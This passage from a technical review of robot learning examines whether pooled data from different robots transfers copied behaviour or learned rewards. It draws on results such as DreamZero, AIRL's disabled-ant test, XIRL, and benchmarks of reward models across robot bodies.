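| Plus joint-command recordings | 75.1% | 50.0% |

The LIBERO figures are for versions whose vision-language part stayed frozen during fine-tuning. With that part unfrozen, the differences were smaller but the first mixture was still the best.

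Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between dissimilar robots, but dilution could also explain it. The first mixture includes DROID's many recordings of a Franka, the arm used in LIBERO, and unless training lasts longer, each added source leaves less time for those recordings. Repeating the test with the amount of training on Franka data held constant would distinguish the two explanations. Every mixture also beat no pretraining, both in simulation and in blind tests on a real arm, so the pooled data still produced positive transfer overall.

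Inconsistent action formats are a more avoidable cause of negative transfer. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) reports that pretraining on several robots' raw actions can do worse than no pretraining, and that converting every action to the camera's frame gave a lasting advantage. X-VLA's early negative transfer also occurred before its developers put all actions into a common format. For RT-1-X, O'Neill and colleagues instead blamed a network too small for its data.

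Too little pooled data can also hurt. In *HEX* (2026), a humanoid robot trained from scratch carried a basket from a bed to a table in 53.3% of trials. Pretraining on only 10–20% of the mixed data cut this to zero, whereas the best full-sized mixture raised it to 86.7%. This was one task, and 53.3% could mean as few as 8 successes in 15 trials, but a drop to zero is unlikely to be chance. Similarly, Kareer and colleagues found that human recordings were useful only after broad pretraining.

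Policies trained with a reward can have this problem too. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) used recorded data and a reward to train walking policies. Pooling data from different robots helped several four-legged models but badly hurt two humanoids, which had few similar robots in the data. Average performance fell below that of separately trained policies. The harm appeared only when much of the data showed poor walking, and not with expert data.

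The largest of the controlled comparisons, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), found gains rather than losses. It compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. The target robot was a pair of Franka arms with 523 hours of its own data. Adding 1,150 hours from 12 other robot setups consistently improved results under changed conditions, on unseen tasks and in following instructions. The added data were a curated part of Open X-Embodiment. A selection from the same collection also helped in the first step of Wang and colleagues' experiment.

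The target robot's demonstrations of other tasks also matter. *EgoX* (2026) started with human recordings, then added other robots' demonstrations, and finally added the target robot's demonstrations of other tasks. Adding other robots' demonstrations improved performance under familiar conditions for five of six combinations of task and robot. Adding the target robot's demonstrations improved performance under unfamiliar conditions for all six.

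## Whether the policy copies movements, goals or general knowledge

Experiments on training data can show that robot A's recordings help robot B, but they rarely show which part of the recordings helps. A recording of someone folding a shirt contains hand motions, but also images of cloth, a room, and the folded shirt at the end. If a policy is built on a web-trained model, that model may already encode much of this information.

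What robot B's policy learned matters for the reward-transfer claim. If the policy only got better at recognizing cloth, no copied behavior transferred. If it learned what a folded shirt looks like and works toward that, a defender of the claim can say it has learned a goal, which is nearly a reward.

| What might explain the gain | Experiment that would isolate it | Result that would support it |
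|---|---|---|
| Reused hand motions | Keep robot A's images and instructions, but remove its movements | Robot B loses most of the gain |
| A shared goal or next outcome | Keep the frames that show results, but cut the movement between them | Robot B keeps most of the gain |
| Knowledge from web pretraining | Give the same pretrained model no robot demonstrations | Robot B does about as well |
| Better vision | Train on robot A's images only to name and locate objects | Robot B keeps most of the gain |

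Several of these can contribute at once, and one may take over when an experimenter removes another. Researchers have run close versions of most of these experiments, but seldom on the same policy.

Better vision explains some gains, such as the lower sensitivity to lighting changes that policies gained from Ji and colleagues' edited recordings. It can't easily explain why RT-2-X improved on tasks that the WidowX had practised but not on unseen objects. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several VLAs have activity patterns that respond to containers in both the camera image and the instruction. Such a pattern would help any robot find the pot. It may have existed before robot training, and running the same analysis on the original vision-language model would show whether it did.

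### Learning from another body's video

DreamZero, which Nvidia published in February 2026, comes closest to a test with the commands removed. It has 14 billion parameters and starts from a video generator pretrained on the web. From recent camera images $o_{\text{past}}$, an instruction $\ell$ and joint readings $q$, it generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the 48 actions that go with them. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* splits this joint prediction into two factors:

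$$p(o_{\text{next}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, \ell, q) = p(o_{\text{next}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, \ell, q)\; p(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{next}}, q).$$

The first factor predicts what will happen if the task goes as it does in the training videos. The second, called inverse dynamics, infers which commands would produce that outcome on this robot. One network learns both. After each chunk of actions, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images so prediction errors don't accumulate.

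The team first trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of remote-controlled work by the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, then tested it on ten tasks missing from that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. It averaged 39.5% task progress, compared with 16.3% for the best pretrained VLA after further training on the same data.

For the transfer experiment, the team recorded nine of those tasks on another two-armed robot, the YAM, and also recorded people doing them. (They left out pulling a cart because operators couldn't do it with the YAM.) With eight demonstrations per task, this came to 20 minutes of robot video and 12 minutes of human video. They trained DreamZero for another 10,000 steps on an even mixture of the new video and the old AgiBot data. In simplified form, the loss for a recording from body $e$ was

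$$L_e = L_e^{\text{video}} + m_e\,L_e^{\text{action}},$$

with $m_e = 1$ for the AgiBot and $m_e = 0$ for the YAM and for people.

| Added video | Average progress on the nine tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 7.6 |
| People, 12 minutes | 54.3% | 10.4 |
| YAM robot, 20 minutes | 55.4% | 9.5 |

The team describes this as a relative improvement of over 42%. DreamZero learned to produce only the AgiBot's commands. The improvement can't come from copying the YAM's commands, because they were left out of the loss, and the human videos contained no commands to copy.

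The network could still have copied motion from the videos, which show hands moving frame by frame. It could have learned the visible path of the hand and then used inverse dynamics to find AgiBot commands that trace it. The clips also show the same tasks as the test, so the network may have learned what the outcome looks like, such as an untied shoelace, or only what the objects look like. Training on only the first and last frame of each clip would remove the path and keep the outcome. Training on clips of other tasks would show how much any extra footage helps.

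The gains are also uncertain. For the robot video, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{7.6^2 + 9.5^2} \approx 12 \text{ points},$$

so a gain of 17 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the human-video gain is about 1.2. Both gains use the same baseline, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first. If the errors mostly reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, a task-by-task comparison could be much more conclusive. The baseline score also seems to come from the original network, without the extra 10,000 steps. A version given those steps on AgiBot data alone would be a fairer comparison.

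Other results in the paper suggest that the predicted outcome guides the action. When DreamZero failed, its predicted video had usually gone wrong first, and the robot then carried out what the video showed. VLAs of similar size, which predict only actions, made no progress on simple pick-and-place tasks after training on the same varied data, while DreamZero reached 50%. But those VLAs started from image-and-text models and DreamZero from a video generator, so the difference in pretraining could also explain the gap.

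Human video probably helped because DreamZero already had so much experience with the AgiBot. In *CLAP*, Liu and Shorinwa (2026) trained models that predict video for many kinds of robot and compared them with one whose representation of actions came from human video alone. When predicting video of a real Franka, their own models had at least 61% less error on a standard visual measure. Kareer and colleagues' policies also needed broad robot pretraining first.

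*DyPES-VLA* (2026) separates outcomes from commands in its network. A shared part learns to predict future frames from video without action labels, and robot-specific parts turn its output into each robot's commands. This design would let researchers remove robot A's commands and keep its outcomes, or the reverse, within one policy.

### General models without robot demonstrations

RT-2-X failed at its tasks when O'Neill and colleagues trained it without web pretraining, but that result doesn't show how well a robot can perform with web knowledge alone. Letting a general-purpose model control a robot tests this more directly.

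*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) connects a frozen vision-language model to a robot through three main commands: move, rotate, and open or close the gripper. The model might output "move forward by 12 mm", which a conventional controller turns into joint motion. The same model also plans subgoals, monitors for mistakes and checks whether each step worked. It had no training on demonstrations of the test tasks. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that includes familiar tasks and changed versions of them.

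| System | Original tasks | Objects moved | Task changed | Time per original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 98.3% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 6 seconds |
| π0.5, without fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 seconds |
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 223 seconds |

π0.5 had learned from a great many demonstrations on other robots, and without fine-tuning it never succeeded. A general model with a few programmed commands did far better. The zeros don't prove that those demonstrations taught π0.5 nothing useful here, since a mismatch in cameras or action conventions can stop a capable policy completely.

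Demonstrations from the benchmark made π0.5 faster than MotorMind and, on the original tasks, more reliable. When the task changed, π0.5 fell 35 points behind MotorMind. With 60 episodes per condition, that gap is too large to be due to chance, but the 15-point gap for moved objects could be.

On a real xArm6, MotorMind put a cube, an ear of corn or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 trials, half of them with a person interfering. Using a stronger general model raised its success rate in simulation from 66.7% to 83.3%. Its failures came mostly from choosing the wrong object or place and from marking a task finished too early.

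*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers more difficult work, testing GPT-6 Astra on eight real robot set-ups without demonstrations. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on a Franka and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. With a pair of many-fingered hands, it failed to grasp a toy in three trials, then succeeded in three out of three after a person wrote grasping routines for it.

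A VLA's success at putting a block in a bowl on an unfamiliar arm may therefore depend little on other robots' demonstrations. Web knowledge would be a less plausible explanation for successful plug insertion. Folding falls somewhere in between, and four trials on one arm are little evidence of whether web knowledge could account for π0.7's T-shirt folding. The makers of these general models don't publish everything in their training data, so robot recordings may have contributed to the models' general knowledge too.

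The same report measures what demonstrations add to a general model. Before the test, GPT-6 Astra could study recordings of successful demonstrations and write notes and code, while its weights stayed fixed. On four simulated humanoid tasks, this raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. Web knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the 20-point gain comes from the demonstrations and the model's preparation with them. The gain shrank as the test tasks became less like the recorded ones. The recordings also came from the benchmarks' own training sets. The report lists other robots' demonstrations among the sources not yet tried. Using them would be one of the cleanest tests of transfer available, because the experimenter could add or remove a robot's recordings without retraining the model.

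*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general model even less control over movement. OpenAI's Astra controls a Unitree G1 humanoid by choosing from five ready-made skills: navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from a drawer. The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and the model built a simulated copy of it. The humanoid then cleared away coffee bags and spoiled cartons, and in a second demonstration it fetched medicine from a drawer it could no longer see. This required no training in that kitchen and no additional policy learning.

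The model decided which drawer to open, but the drawer skill already specified how to open it, by lining up with the handle, hooking it, and walking backward. So HomeBody is evidence that general knowledge can replace demonstrations for choosing and ordering steps, but almost no evidence that it can do so for producing the movements. Huh and colleagues present two demonstrations of the robot without success rates, so we can't tell how often it fails or whether the choices or the skills cause the failures.

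### What activations inside the network show

A policy's internal activity could in principle reveal what it shares between robots. One common approach is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an action. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat y = w^\top z + b ,$$

where $z$ is the list of activations and $\hat y$ might be the height of the gripper. To test for sharing, a researcher would fit $w$ and $b$ on robot A's recordings and use them unchanged on robot B's. If the readings are still accurate, both robots' recordings encode the height in the same way.

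Much of the published work doesn't address whether a policy copies movements, goals or general knowledge. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses probes to read gripper position and wrist angle from three policies, but it compares the policies on recordings from a single type of robot. Agreement between them means that different networks encode one robot's position similarly. The authors also warn that part of this agreement is built in, because they fit the probes for every network to the same labels.

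Instead of probes, many papers offer a picture in which recordings from different robots overlap. They often make it with t-SNE, a method that draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane. It turns the original distances into probabilities $p_{ij}$ that points $i$ and $j$ are neighbors, computes matching probabilities $q_{ij}$ for the drawing, and moves the points around to reduce

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

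The penalty for placing distant points close together is small compared with the penalty for placing true neighbors far apart, so two groups can overlap in the drawing even though the network represents them separately.

Real overlap can be uninformative too. If a network turned every recording into the same list of numbers, human and robot points would coincide perfectly, but the list would contain no information about the task. Separate clusters are also weak evidence that little is shared. If one number in the list identified the robot and all the others described the shirt in the same way for both, the plot might show two clusters even though nearly all the numbers had the same meaning for human and robot.

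A retrieval test is better because it measures whether matching motions lie close together. *GALA* (2026) takes the representation of a movement by one body, finds the most similar one from another body, and checks whether both belong to the same class of motion. There are three classes, and the score averages over them, so guessing gives 33.3%. In the test with people and robots, an earlier method called METIS scored 33.3% and the full version of GALA scored 45.7%. So GALA's representation contains some information about motion that bodies share, but the closest match was the wrong kind of movement more than half the time.

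*Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) goes further by using the representation. The researchers took a code that the network had extracted from one robot's movement and gave it to a video predictor with an image of another robot. With extra training on motion, the predicted video contained no traces of the first robot. They judged this by eye, and a video predictor isn't a policy, but this kind of experiment can show that a shared representation has an effect.

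Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran such an experiment on policies. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then overwrote its activations with them while the robot faced the scene for task B:

$$z_t^{B} \leftarrow z_t^{A} \quad \text{at every time step } t .$$

π0.5 repeated the path from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. If the activations stood for "put the soup in the basket", the robot should have looked for soup in the new scene. A real UR10e arm also repeated the recorded movement. When the researchers moved the original block by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on another block or on empty air.

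This is strong evidence that part of π0.5 replays movements tied to positions in space. But Grant and colleagues overwrote late layers of the action expert, where we would expect the path to be set already. They conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert generates the motion. The effect was much weaker in two other policies, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

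The injected activations came from the same robot that received them, so the experiment doesn't test sharing between bodies. Researchers could easily adapt it by recording activations from the vision-language part while robot A folds a shirt, then injecting them while the same network controls robot B. If robot B folded the shirt with its own joint motions, that would indicate a shared goal, whereas a hand path copied from robot A would indicate reused motion.

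### Whether adapting to a body requires a reward

Suppose a policy puts a sleeve in the same place with two different arms. Because the result is the same even though the joint motions differ, the policy may seem to represent the result internally. If it finds whichever motion produces that result, it looks as if it is maximizing a reward. On this view, cross-embodiment policies don't refute the claim that only rewards transfer, because they transferred a reward that nobody had written down.

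The first step of the argument fails in some cases. A command such as "move the hand 4 cm" produces different joint motions on different arms because the controller adapts it to each arm, so the policy doesn't need to represent where the sleeve should end up. Separate policies, each cloned from one robot's data, also produce different motions for the same task. The argument is more convincing when robot B does something that was demonstrated only on robot A, and more convincing still when robot B's hand takes a different path. π0.7's vertical grasp on the UR5e arms looks like such a case, although the policy may already have learned that grasp from other tasks.

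Let's grant that the policy does represent the goal. A goal picks out one outcome, or a set of them, whereas a reward function scores them all. Let $x$ be the area of cloth outside the target rectangle and $c$ the number of creases, and consider three rewards:

$$R_1 = -x, \qquad R_2 = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x = c = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad R_3 = -x - 100c .$$

A perfect fold scores highest under all three rewards. Suppose robot B's arms are too short for a perfect fold, and it can leave either 50 square centimeters outside the rectangle with two creases or 100 with none. The creased shirt scores higher under $R_1$, the smooth one scores higher under $R_3$, and the two tie under $R_2$. A policy that represents only the perfect fold provides no basis for choosing between them. A reward would be most useful on a new body in this situation, where the body can't produce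 the perfect fold.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* draws the same distinction for robot benchmarks. A goal condition can check whether the bacon is cooked. But someone who asks for breakfast would accept toast, prefer egg and toast, and also like coffee, and they would value all of it less after leaving the house. The paper therefore proposes scoring robots by a utility that depends on both the outcome and when it occurs.

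Planning requires comparing several predicted outcomes, whereas DreamZero generates one future that fits the instruction and acts on it. Liu and Shorinwa built a planner from their video model. For each decision, they took two candidate action sequences from π0.5 and two from another policy, and used the video model to predict the result of each. The video model had no way to rank these results, so they used a separate vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, to score them. The combination matched or beat both policies on all five single-arm tasks.

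Ranking outcomes from best to worst by the probability the video model assigns them would only rank them by how typical they are of the demonstrations. If operators usually left one sleeve sticking out, that fold would rank above a perfect one. Scoring each action by its probability under a cloned policy doesn't help either, because maximizing that reward only reproduces the policy, which is the extreme case in Fu and colleagues' analysis.

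Some policies may contain something closer to a ranking. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains linear probes to read task progress from π0.5's activations to monitor the robot as it works. Cloning alone could lead a network to encode progress, since the right action depends on how much of the task is done. But an estimate that a shirt is 80% folded doesn't rank two finished shirts, and a probe can read a quantity that the policy never uses. An experimenter could test whether the policy uses the estimate by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and watching whether the robot's behavior changes. To look for a reward, the experimenter would have to make the usual outcome impossible, offer several imperfect ones, and see whether the policy chooses among them in the same order on both robots.

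## How learned rewards perform when the body changes

If the laundry learned a reward from robot A's recordings instead of cloning the recorded behavior, using that reward on robot B would take two steps, and either could fail.

### From a score to a folded shirt

The reward function must first score what robot B observes. In a simulator it can read the sleeve's position directly, but on a real robot it receives camera images that show an unfamiliar arm. If every good fold in the recordings ended with robot A's white gripper parked on the left, the reward may depend partly on the gripper. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that bodies also differ in their contacts with objects, available actions and style of movement. Engineers can check this step before robot B moves, since scoring a video takes few resources and can't damage anything.

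Robot B then has to find behavior that scores well. A planner needs a model of how cloth responds when pulled, and good models are hard to build. Trial and error doesn't need a model, but it takes robot time, someone has to lay out the shirt again after each attempt, and a bad attempt can damage the robot or the shirt.

Trial and error also magnifies mistakes in the score. Suppose robot B at first folds correctly in 1 attempt out of 100. The reward model recognizes 90% of good folds and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. The share of passed attempts that are real successes is

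$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15 ,$$

so most of what the robot learns to repeat is failure. If it already succeeded half the time, the same reward model would be right about 95% of the attempts it passed. A learned reward is therefore least reliable when the robot knows least, as it does on a new body with no policy to start from.

### An ant that lost the use of two legs

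The classic evidence for the reward-transfer claim comes from Fu and colleagues. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy tries to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the expert has a fixed form:

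$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward to carry over, and $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping term, the part of a learned reward that is harmless on the original body but can mislead on another. Since $g$ takes only the state as input, it can't reward the expert's actions directly.

Fu and colleagues proved that if a reward depends only on the state and explains the expert's behavior in one setting, it stays correct under any dynamics. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that chains of possible transitions link all the states. They tested this in a randomly generated world with 16 states and four actions. After they changed the transitions, the state-only reward still led to the best behavior, while a reward that also took the action as input led to behavior only slightly better than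 random choice.

For a harder test, they learned rewards from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forward. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, and trained a new policy on the altered ant with each learned reward. For comparison, they ran a copied policy on the altered ant without retraining it. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
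|---|---|
| Copied policy, no further training | −58.8 |
| Reward from an earlier method (state-only version) | −43.4 |
| AIRL's state-only reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |

With the copied policy, which had worked almost perfectly on the healthy ant, the disabled ant didn't move forward at all. With AIRL's reward, it turned to face the way it was going and crawled on its hind legs. The old strategy had become impossible, and the reward led to a new one that no demonstration had shown.

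The choice of method matters a great deal, since the other learned reward did hardly better than the copied policy. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the test with a different method and also got a crawling ant, which used its disabled legs as supports. But *f-IRL* could not reproduce AIRL's published score, and AIRL's reward scored less than half as much as the true reward. Making the reward depend only on the state can hurt even when the body stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

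The comparison with copying is also lopsided. The copied policy came from one healthy ant, so we would expect this kind of single-body clone to fail, and only the reward-based policy could practise on the disabled ant. Fu and colleagues trained the copied policy with GAIL, an imitation method that also uses a classifier, rather than with behavioral cloning. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses these tests, notes that the goal and the number of action dimensions stay the same, as they do in the formal work.

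### A reward learned from differently shaped agents

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) learned a reward from several bodies at once and then used it on another. Their method needs only videos of the task, with no record of the actions.

An encoder $\phi$ turns each image into a list of 32 numbers. To train it, the researchers take a frame from one agent's video, find the most similar point in another agent's video, and then look for the closest match to that point back in the first video. If the search returns to frame 50 after starting at frame 20, training adjusts the encoder to reduce the gap. The round trip works only if the encoder represents how far the task has come, since the agents differ in shape and speed. The reward is then

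$$R(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the average encoding of the final frames and $\kappa$ sets the scale. For the laundry, $g$ would be the average encoding of a folded shirt, and robot B's reward would rise as its own camera image came closer to it.

Zakka and colleagues tested the reward in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a target zone. Three agents were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a disc with two fingers. The long stick could sweep up all the debris at once, but the disc often had to move one piece at a time, and its demonstrations took more than twice as long on average. For each agent in turn, they trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other three, then used the reward to train that agent by trial and error. Every agent learned the task, and did so faster than with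 rewards from other video-based methods.

This is a real change of body, and the reward had never been trained on the agent that learned from it. But the experiment compared it only with other rewards, so it doesn't show that a reward transfers further than a copied policy. The learning agents also received the exact positions of the debris, which a laundry robot would have to work out from its cameras. In another test, videos of people pushing an object helped a simulated robot arm learn to do the same, but the researchers did not train a real robot.

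XIRL also depends on every video showing a successful attempt at the same task, as *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) points out. A few recordings that ended with a crumpled shirt would move $g$ away from a good fold.

### Reward models trained on many robots

Newer reward models cover many tasks and take the instruction as input. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on more than a million recordings from 21 embodiments. The model predicts how much of the task is done at each frame and can also compare two attempts.

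Successful demonstrations alone, such as the laundry's recordings of good folds, are poor training data for a learned reward. Progress in them rises with time, so a model can do well by estimating how much time has passed. Liang and colleagues therefore added failed attempts, videos paired with the wrong instruction, and videos that run backward partway through. They tested how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A version that learned only to predict progress scored 0.31. Learning to compare attempts raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

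The researchers recorded the test videos themselves, in places that were not in the training data. That data included the Franka and xArm arms but not the Trossen or SO-101, and it appears not to have included the Koch either.

| Test robot | In the training data | Ranking score | Picks the better of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, first site | Yes | 0.63 | 75% |
| Franka, second site | Yes | 0.57 | 85% |
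| xArm | Yes | 0.75 | 89% |
| Koch (two arms) | Apparently not | 0.48 | 79% |
| Trossen (two arms) | No | 0.57 | 76% |
| SO-101 | No | 0.87 | 90% |

The average ranking score is 0.65 for the familiar robots and 0.64 for the unfamiliar ones. This isn't a controlled comparison, because each robot did different tasks and the SO-101's were simple pick-and-place. Still, the scores did not collapse to zero on unfamiliar robots, as those of released policies did on unfamiliar arms. A reward model's task is easier because it only has to recognize that the bread is in the oven, while a policy must also produce the motion that puts it there.

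In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model to grade whole recordings from 1 to 5. It was off by 0.67 grades on average, the lowest error among 22 models, but by 1.39 on recordings from one two-armed xArm. The test held out tasks rather than robots, so it doesn't measure transfer to a new body. Training a smaller version without artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45, which is further evidence that a reward model needs more than good demonstrations.

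For *RoboValue*, an October 2026 benchmark, Liu, Du and colleagues filmed two-armed robots doing 35 tasks, then repeated the tests on the same tasks with other two-armed robots. The table shows how often each model scored a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one, and how often it scored the correct instruction above four slightly altered ones. The altered instructions named a different object, action, place or condition.

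| Model | Success over failure: standard robots | Other robots | Correct instruction: standard robots | Other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90% | 92% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 90% | 47% | 38% |
| Robometer | 81% | 85% | 29% | 29% |

Changing the robot made little difference to how well the models recognized success. These are common robots, and a model may have trained on the second set too, so the benchmark may not test unseen bodies. The remaining errors have little to do with the body. All three models often scored an unrequested task, such as moving the wrong object, at least as highly as the requested one. They were also poor at detecting whether an attempt to fix a mistake had worked.

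GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, matched the best specialized reward model at recognizing success, so general knowledge may also explain some of these results.

A reward based on video also misses whatever the camera can't see. Liang and colleagues list contact forces and the firmness of a grasp among the things their model can't sense directly. For example, a table may look wiped when the robot has barely pressed on it.

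### Learning from these rewards on real robots

Lee and colleagues used their reward model to train a real WidowX arm by trial and error. Its starting policy, cloned from the Bridge recordings, put a toy monkey on a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. After practice with the learned reward, the success rates rose to 50% and 80%. When a person judged each attempt instead, they rose to 75% and 90%. With 20 trials per result, the gaps between the learned and human rewards could be chance, but the improvements over the starting policy could not.

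Liang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Franka with π0. Within 45 minutes of practice, the policy's success rate at taking a bowl from a dish rack rose from 20% to 85%. With the RoboReward model scoring the attempts instead, it reached only 55%, because RoboReward often gave the maximum score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. A person still had to reset the scene between attempts.

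Both experiments started from a policy cloned on the same kind of arm, so they tested the reward on a new task but not a new body. The learning method, DSRL, also leaves the cloned policy's weights unchanged. Policies such as π0 turn random numbers into actions, and DSRL learns which numbers to feed in. It can therefore only select the best of the motions the policy can already produce. If robot B had to crawl where robot A ran, DSRL would help only if the cloned policy could already crawl.

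Robometer also trained policies on the SO-101, a robot missing from the reward model's training data. The policies learned from recorded SO-101 demonstrations, some good and some clumsy, rather than from the robot's own attempts. The learning algorithm used Robometer's scores to choose which parts of the recordings to favor. Average success was 2.4 times that achieved with the best alternative reward. A learned reward can therefore be useful on an unfamiliar body, but the SO-101 demonstrations had already supplied the motions.

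### What several bodies can reveal about the reward

These reward models learn from progress labels and comparisons. None of them recovers the goal from the operators' choices, as inverse reinforcement learning is meant to do. Pooled data could also help inverse reinforcement learning, because data from a second body can rule out rewards that fit the data from the first.

Suppose robot A's operator always smooths the shirt before folding it. A smooth shirt may be part of the goal, or robot A may be unable to grip a wrinkled sleeve. If robot B grips wrinkled sleeves easily and its operator still smooths the shirt, it becomes much more likely that a smooth shirt is part of the goal.

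Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and, a year later, Rolland and colleagues in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turned this idea into mathematics. Assume that the expert is slightly random, and that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Then any reward that explains the expert's policy $\pi$ has the form

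$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The recordings reveal the policy $\pi$, and the robot's body determines the transition probabilities $P$. Nothing determines $V$, the long-run value of each state, so we can choose any numbers for it and the formula still returns a reward that fits the behavior perfectly. With 16 states, we can choose 16 numbers freely.

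Now let an expert with the same reward control a second body, with policy $\pi'$, transitions $P'$ and values $V'$. Both formulas must give the same $R$, so for every action $a$

$$(I - \gamma P_a)V - (I - \gamma P'_a)V' = \log \pi'_a - \log \pi_a .$$

With 16 states and four actions, this gives 64 equations in 32 unknowns. Adding the same constant to every entry of $V$ and $V'$ leaves the equations true, so the solution is never unique. If the system's matrix has rank $2|S|-1$, or 31 here, solutions differ only by such a constant. The two experts then determine the reward up to a constant, which does not affect any decision.

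Two bodies have "sufficiently different dynamics" when the rank condition holds. If they respond identically, then $P' = P$ and the second expert provides no new information about the reward. This happens when controllers make the same hand command have the same effect on two arms, which also lets a copied policy transfer easily. When bodies respond differently to the same command, copying is harder, but the second expert provides more information about the goal.

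Real robot data violate nearly every assumption behind this result:

- The experts must choose well for their body, with a known amount of randomness. Even experienced operators often failed to fold shirts with the heavy UR5e arms.
- All experts must want the same thing. One lab may tell its operators to work fast and another to move smoothly.
- The states and actions must match across bodies, and the formula needs the transition probabilities. For cloth, nobody knows them.
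- The data must show what the expert would do in every state. Demonstrations cover only a narrow path through the possibilities.

The result shows that data pooled across robots could in principle resolve an ambiguity that no amount of data from one robot can, but it doesn't show that Open X-Embodiment is enough to do so.

### Rewards inside copied data

Rewards have also shaped the data that policies copy. π0.7's training data included quality and mistake labels, as well as attempts by an earlier policy, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which Physical Intelligence had improved by reinforcement learning.

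The method, called RECAP, uses demonstrations and the robot's own attempts to train a value function that predicts how well an attempt will go from a given moment. If the value is minus the time still needed, a robot 40 seconds from finishing has a value of −40. If a one-second move lowers the estimate to 35 seconds, its advantage is 4, the five seconds saved minus the one second spent. A one-second fumble that raises the estimate to 45 has an advantage of −6.

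RECAP turns each advantage into a yes-or-no label $I$, which indicates whether the action was better than a threshold. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, the policy then learns by supervised learning, both with and without the label:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, \ell)\right].$$

The first term is ordinary behavioral cloning, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second. When the robot runs, the software requests actions labeled "good". The robot then makes new attempts, and the cycle can repeat.

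Someone who thinks only rewards transfer could argue that π0.7 isn't a case of copied behavior. A quality grade from 1 to 5 is a coarse reward, and asking for grade 5 means asking for a high reward. This is a fair objection to calling π0.7 pure imitation.

But the grades were for attempts that robots had already made. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of the UR5e arms folding laundry, so it had no attempts by those arms to grade, and the arms didn't practise folding to improve a score. A policy was transferred to them, not the reward. The reward helped determine which behavior was worth copying, much like removing the worst recordings before training.

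The published ablations don't repeat the T-shirt test without the grades, so how much the grades helped with the transfer is unknown. The objection also doesn't apply to some other results. O'Neill and colleagues trained RT-2-X without quality grades, and the people who sorted eggs for Kareer and colleagues supplied demonstrations but no scores.

### The routes compared

A laundry today could choose between a cloned policy, a transferred reward and a combination of the two.

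| | Pooled cloned policy | Transferred reward, no starting policy | Cloned policy improved with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the target robot | None for simple tasks on similar arms, otherwise its other tasks or new demonstrations | No demonstrations | Usually enough for a starting policy |
| Practice on the target robot | None | A great deal, so far in simulation | About 45 minutes in the π0 experiment |
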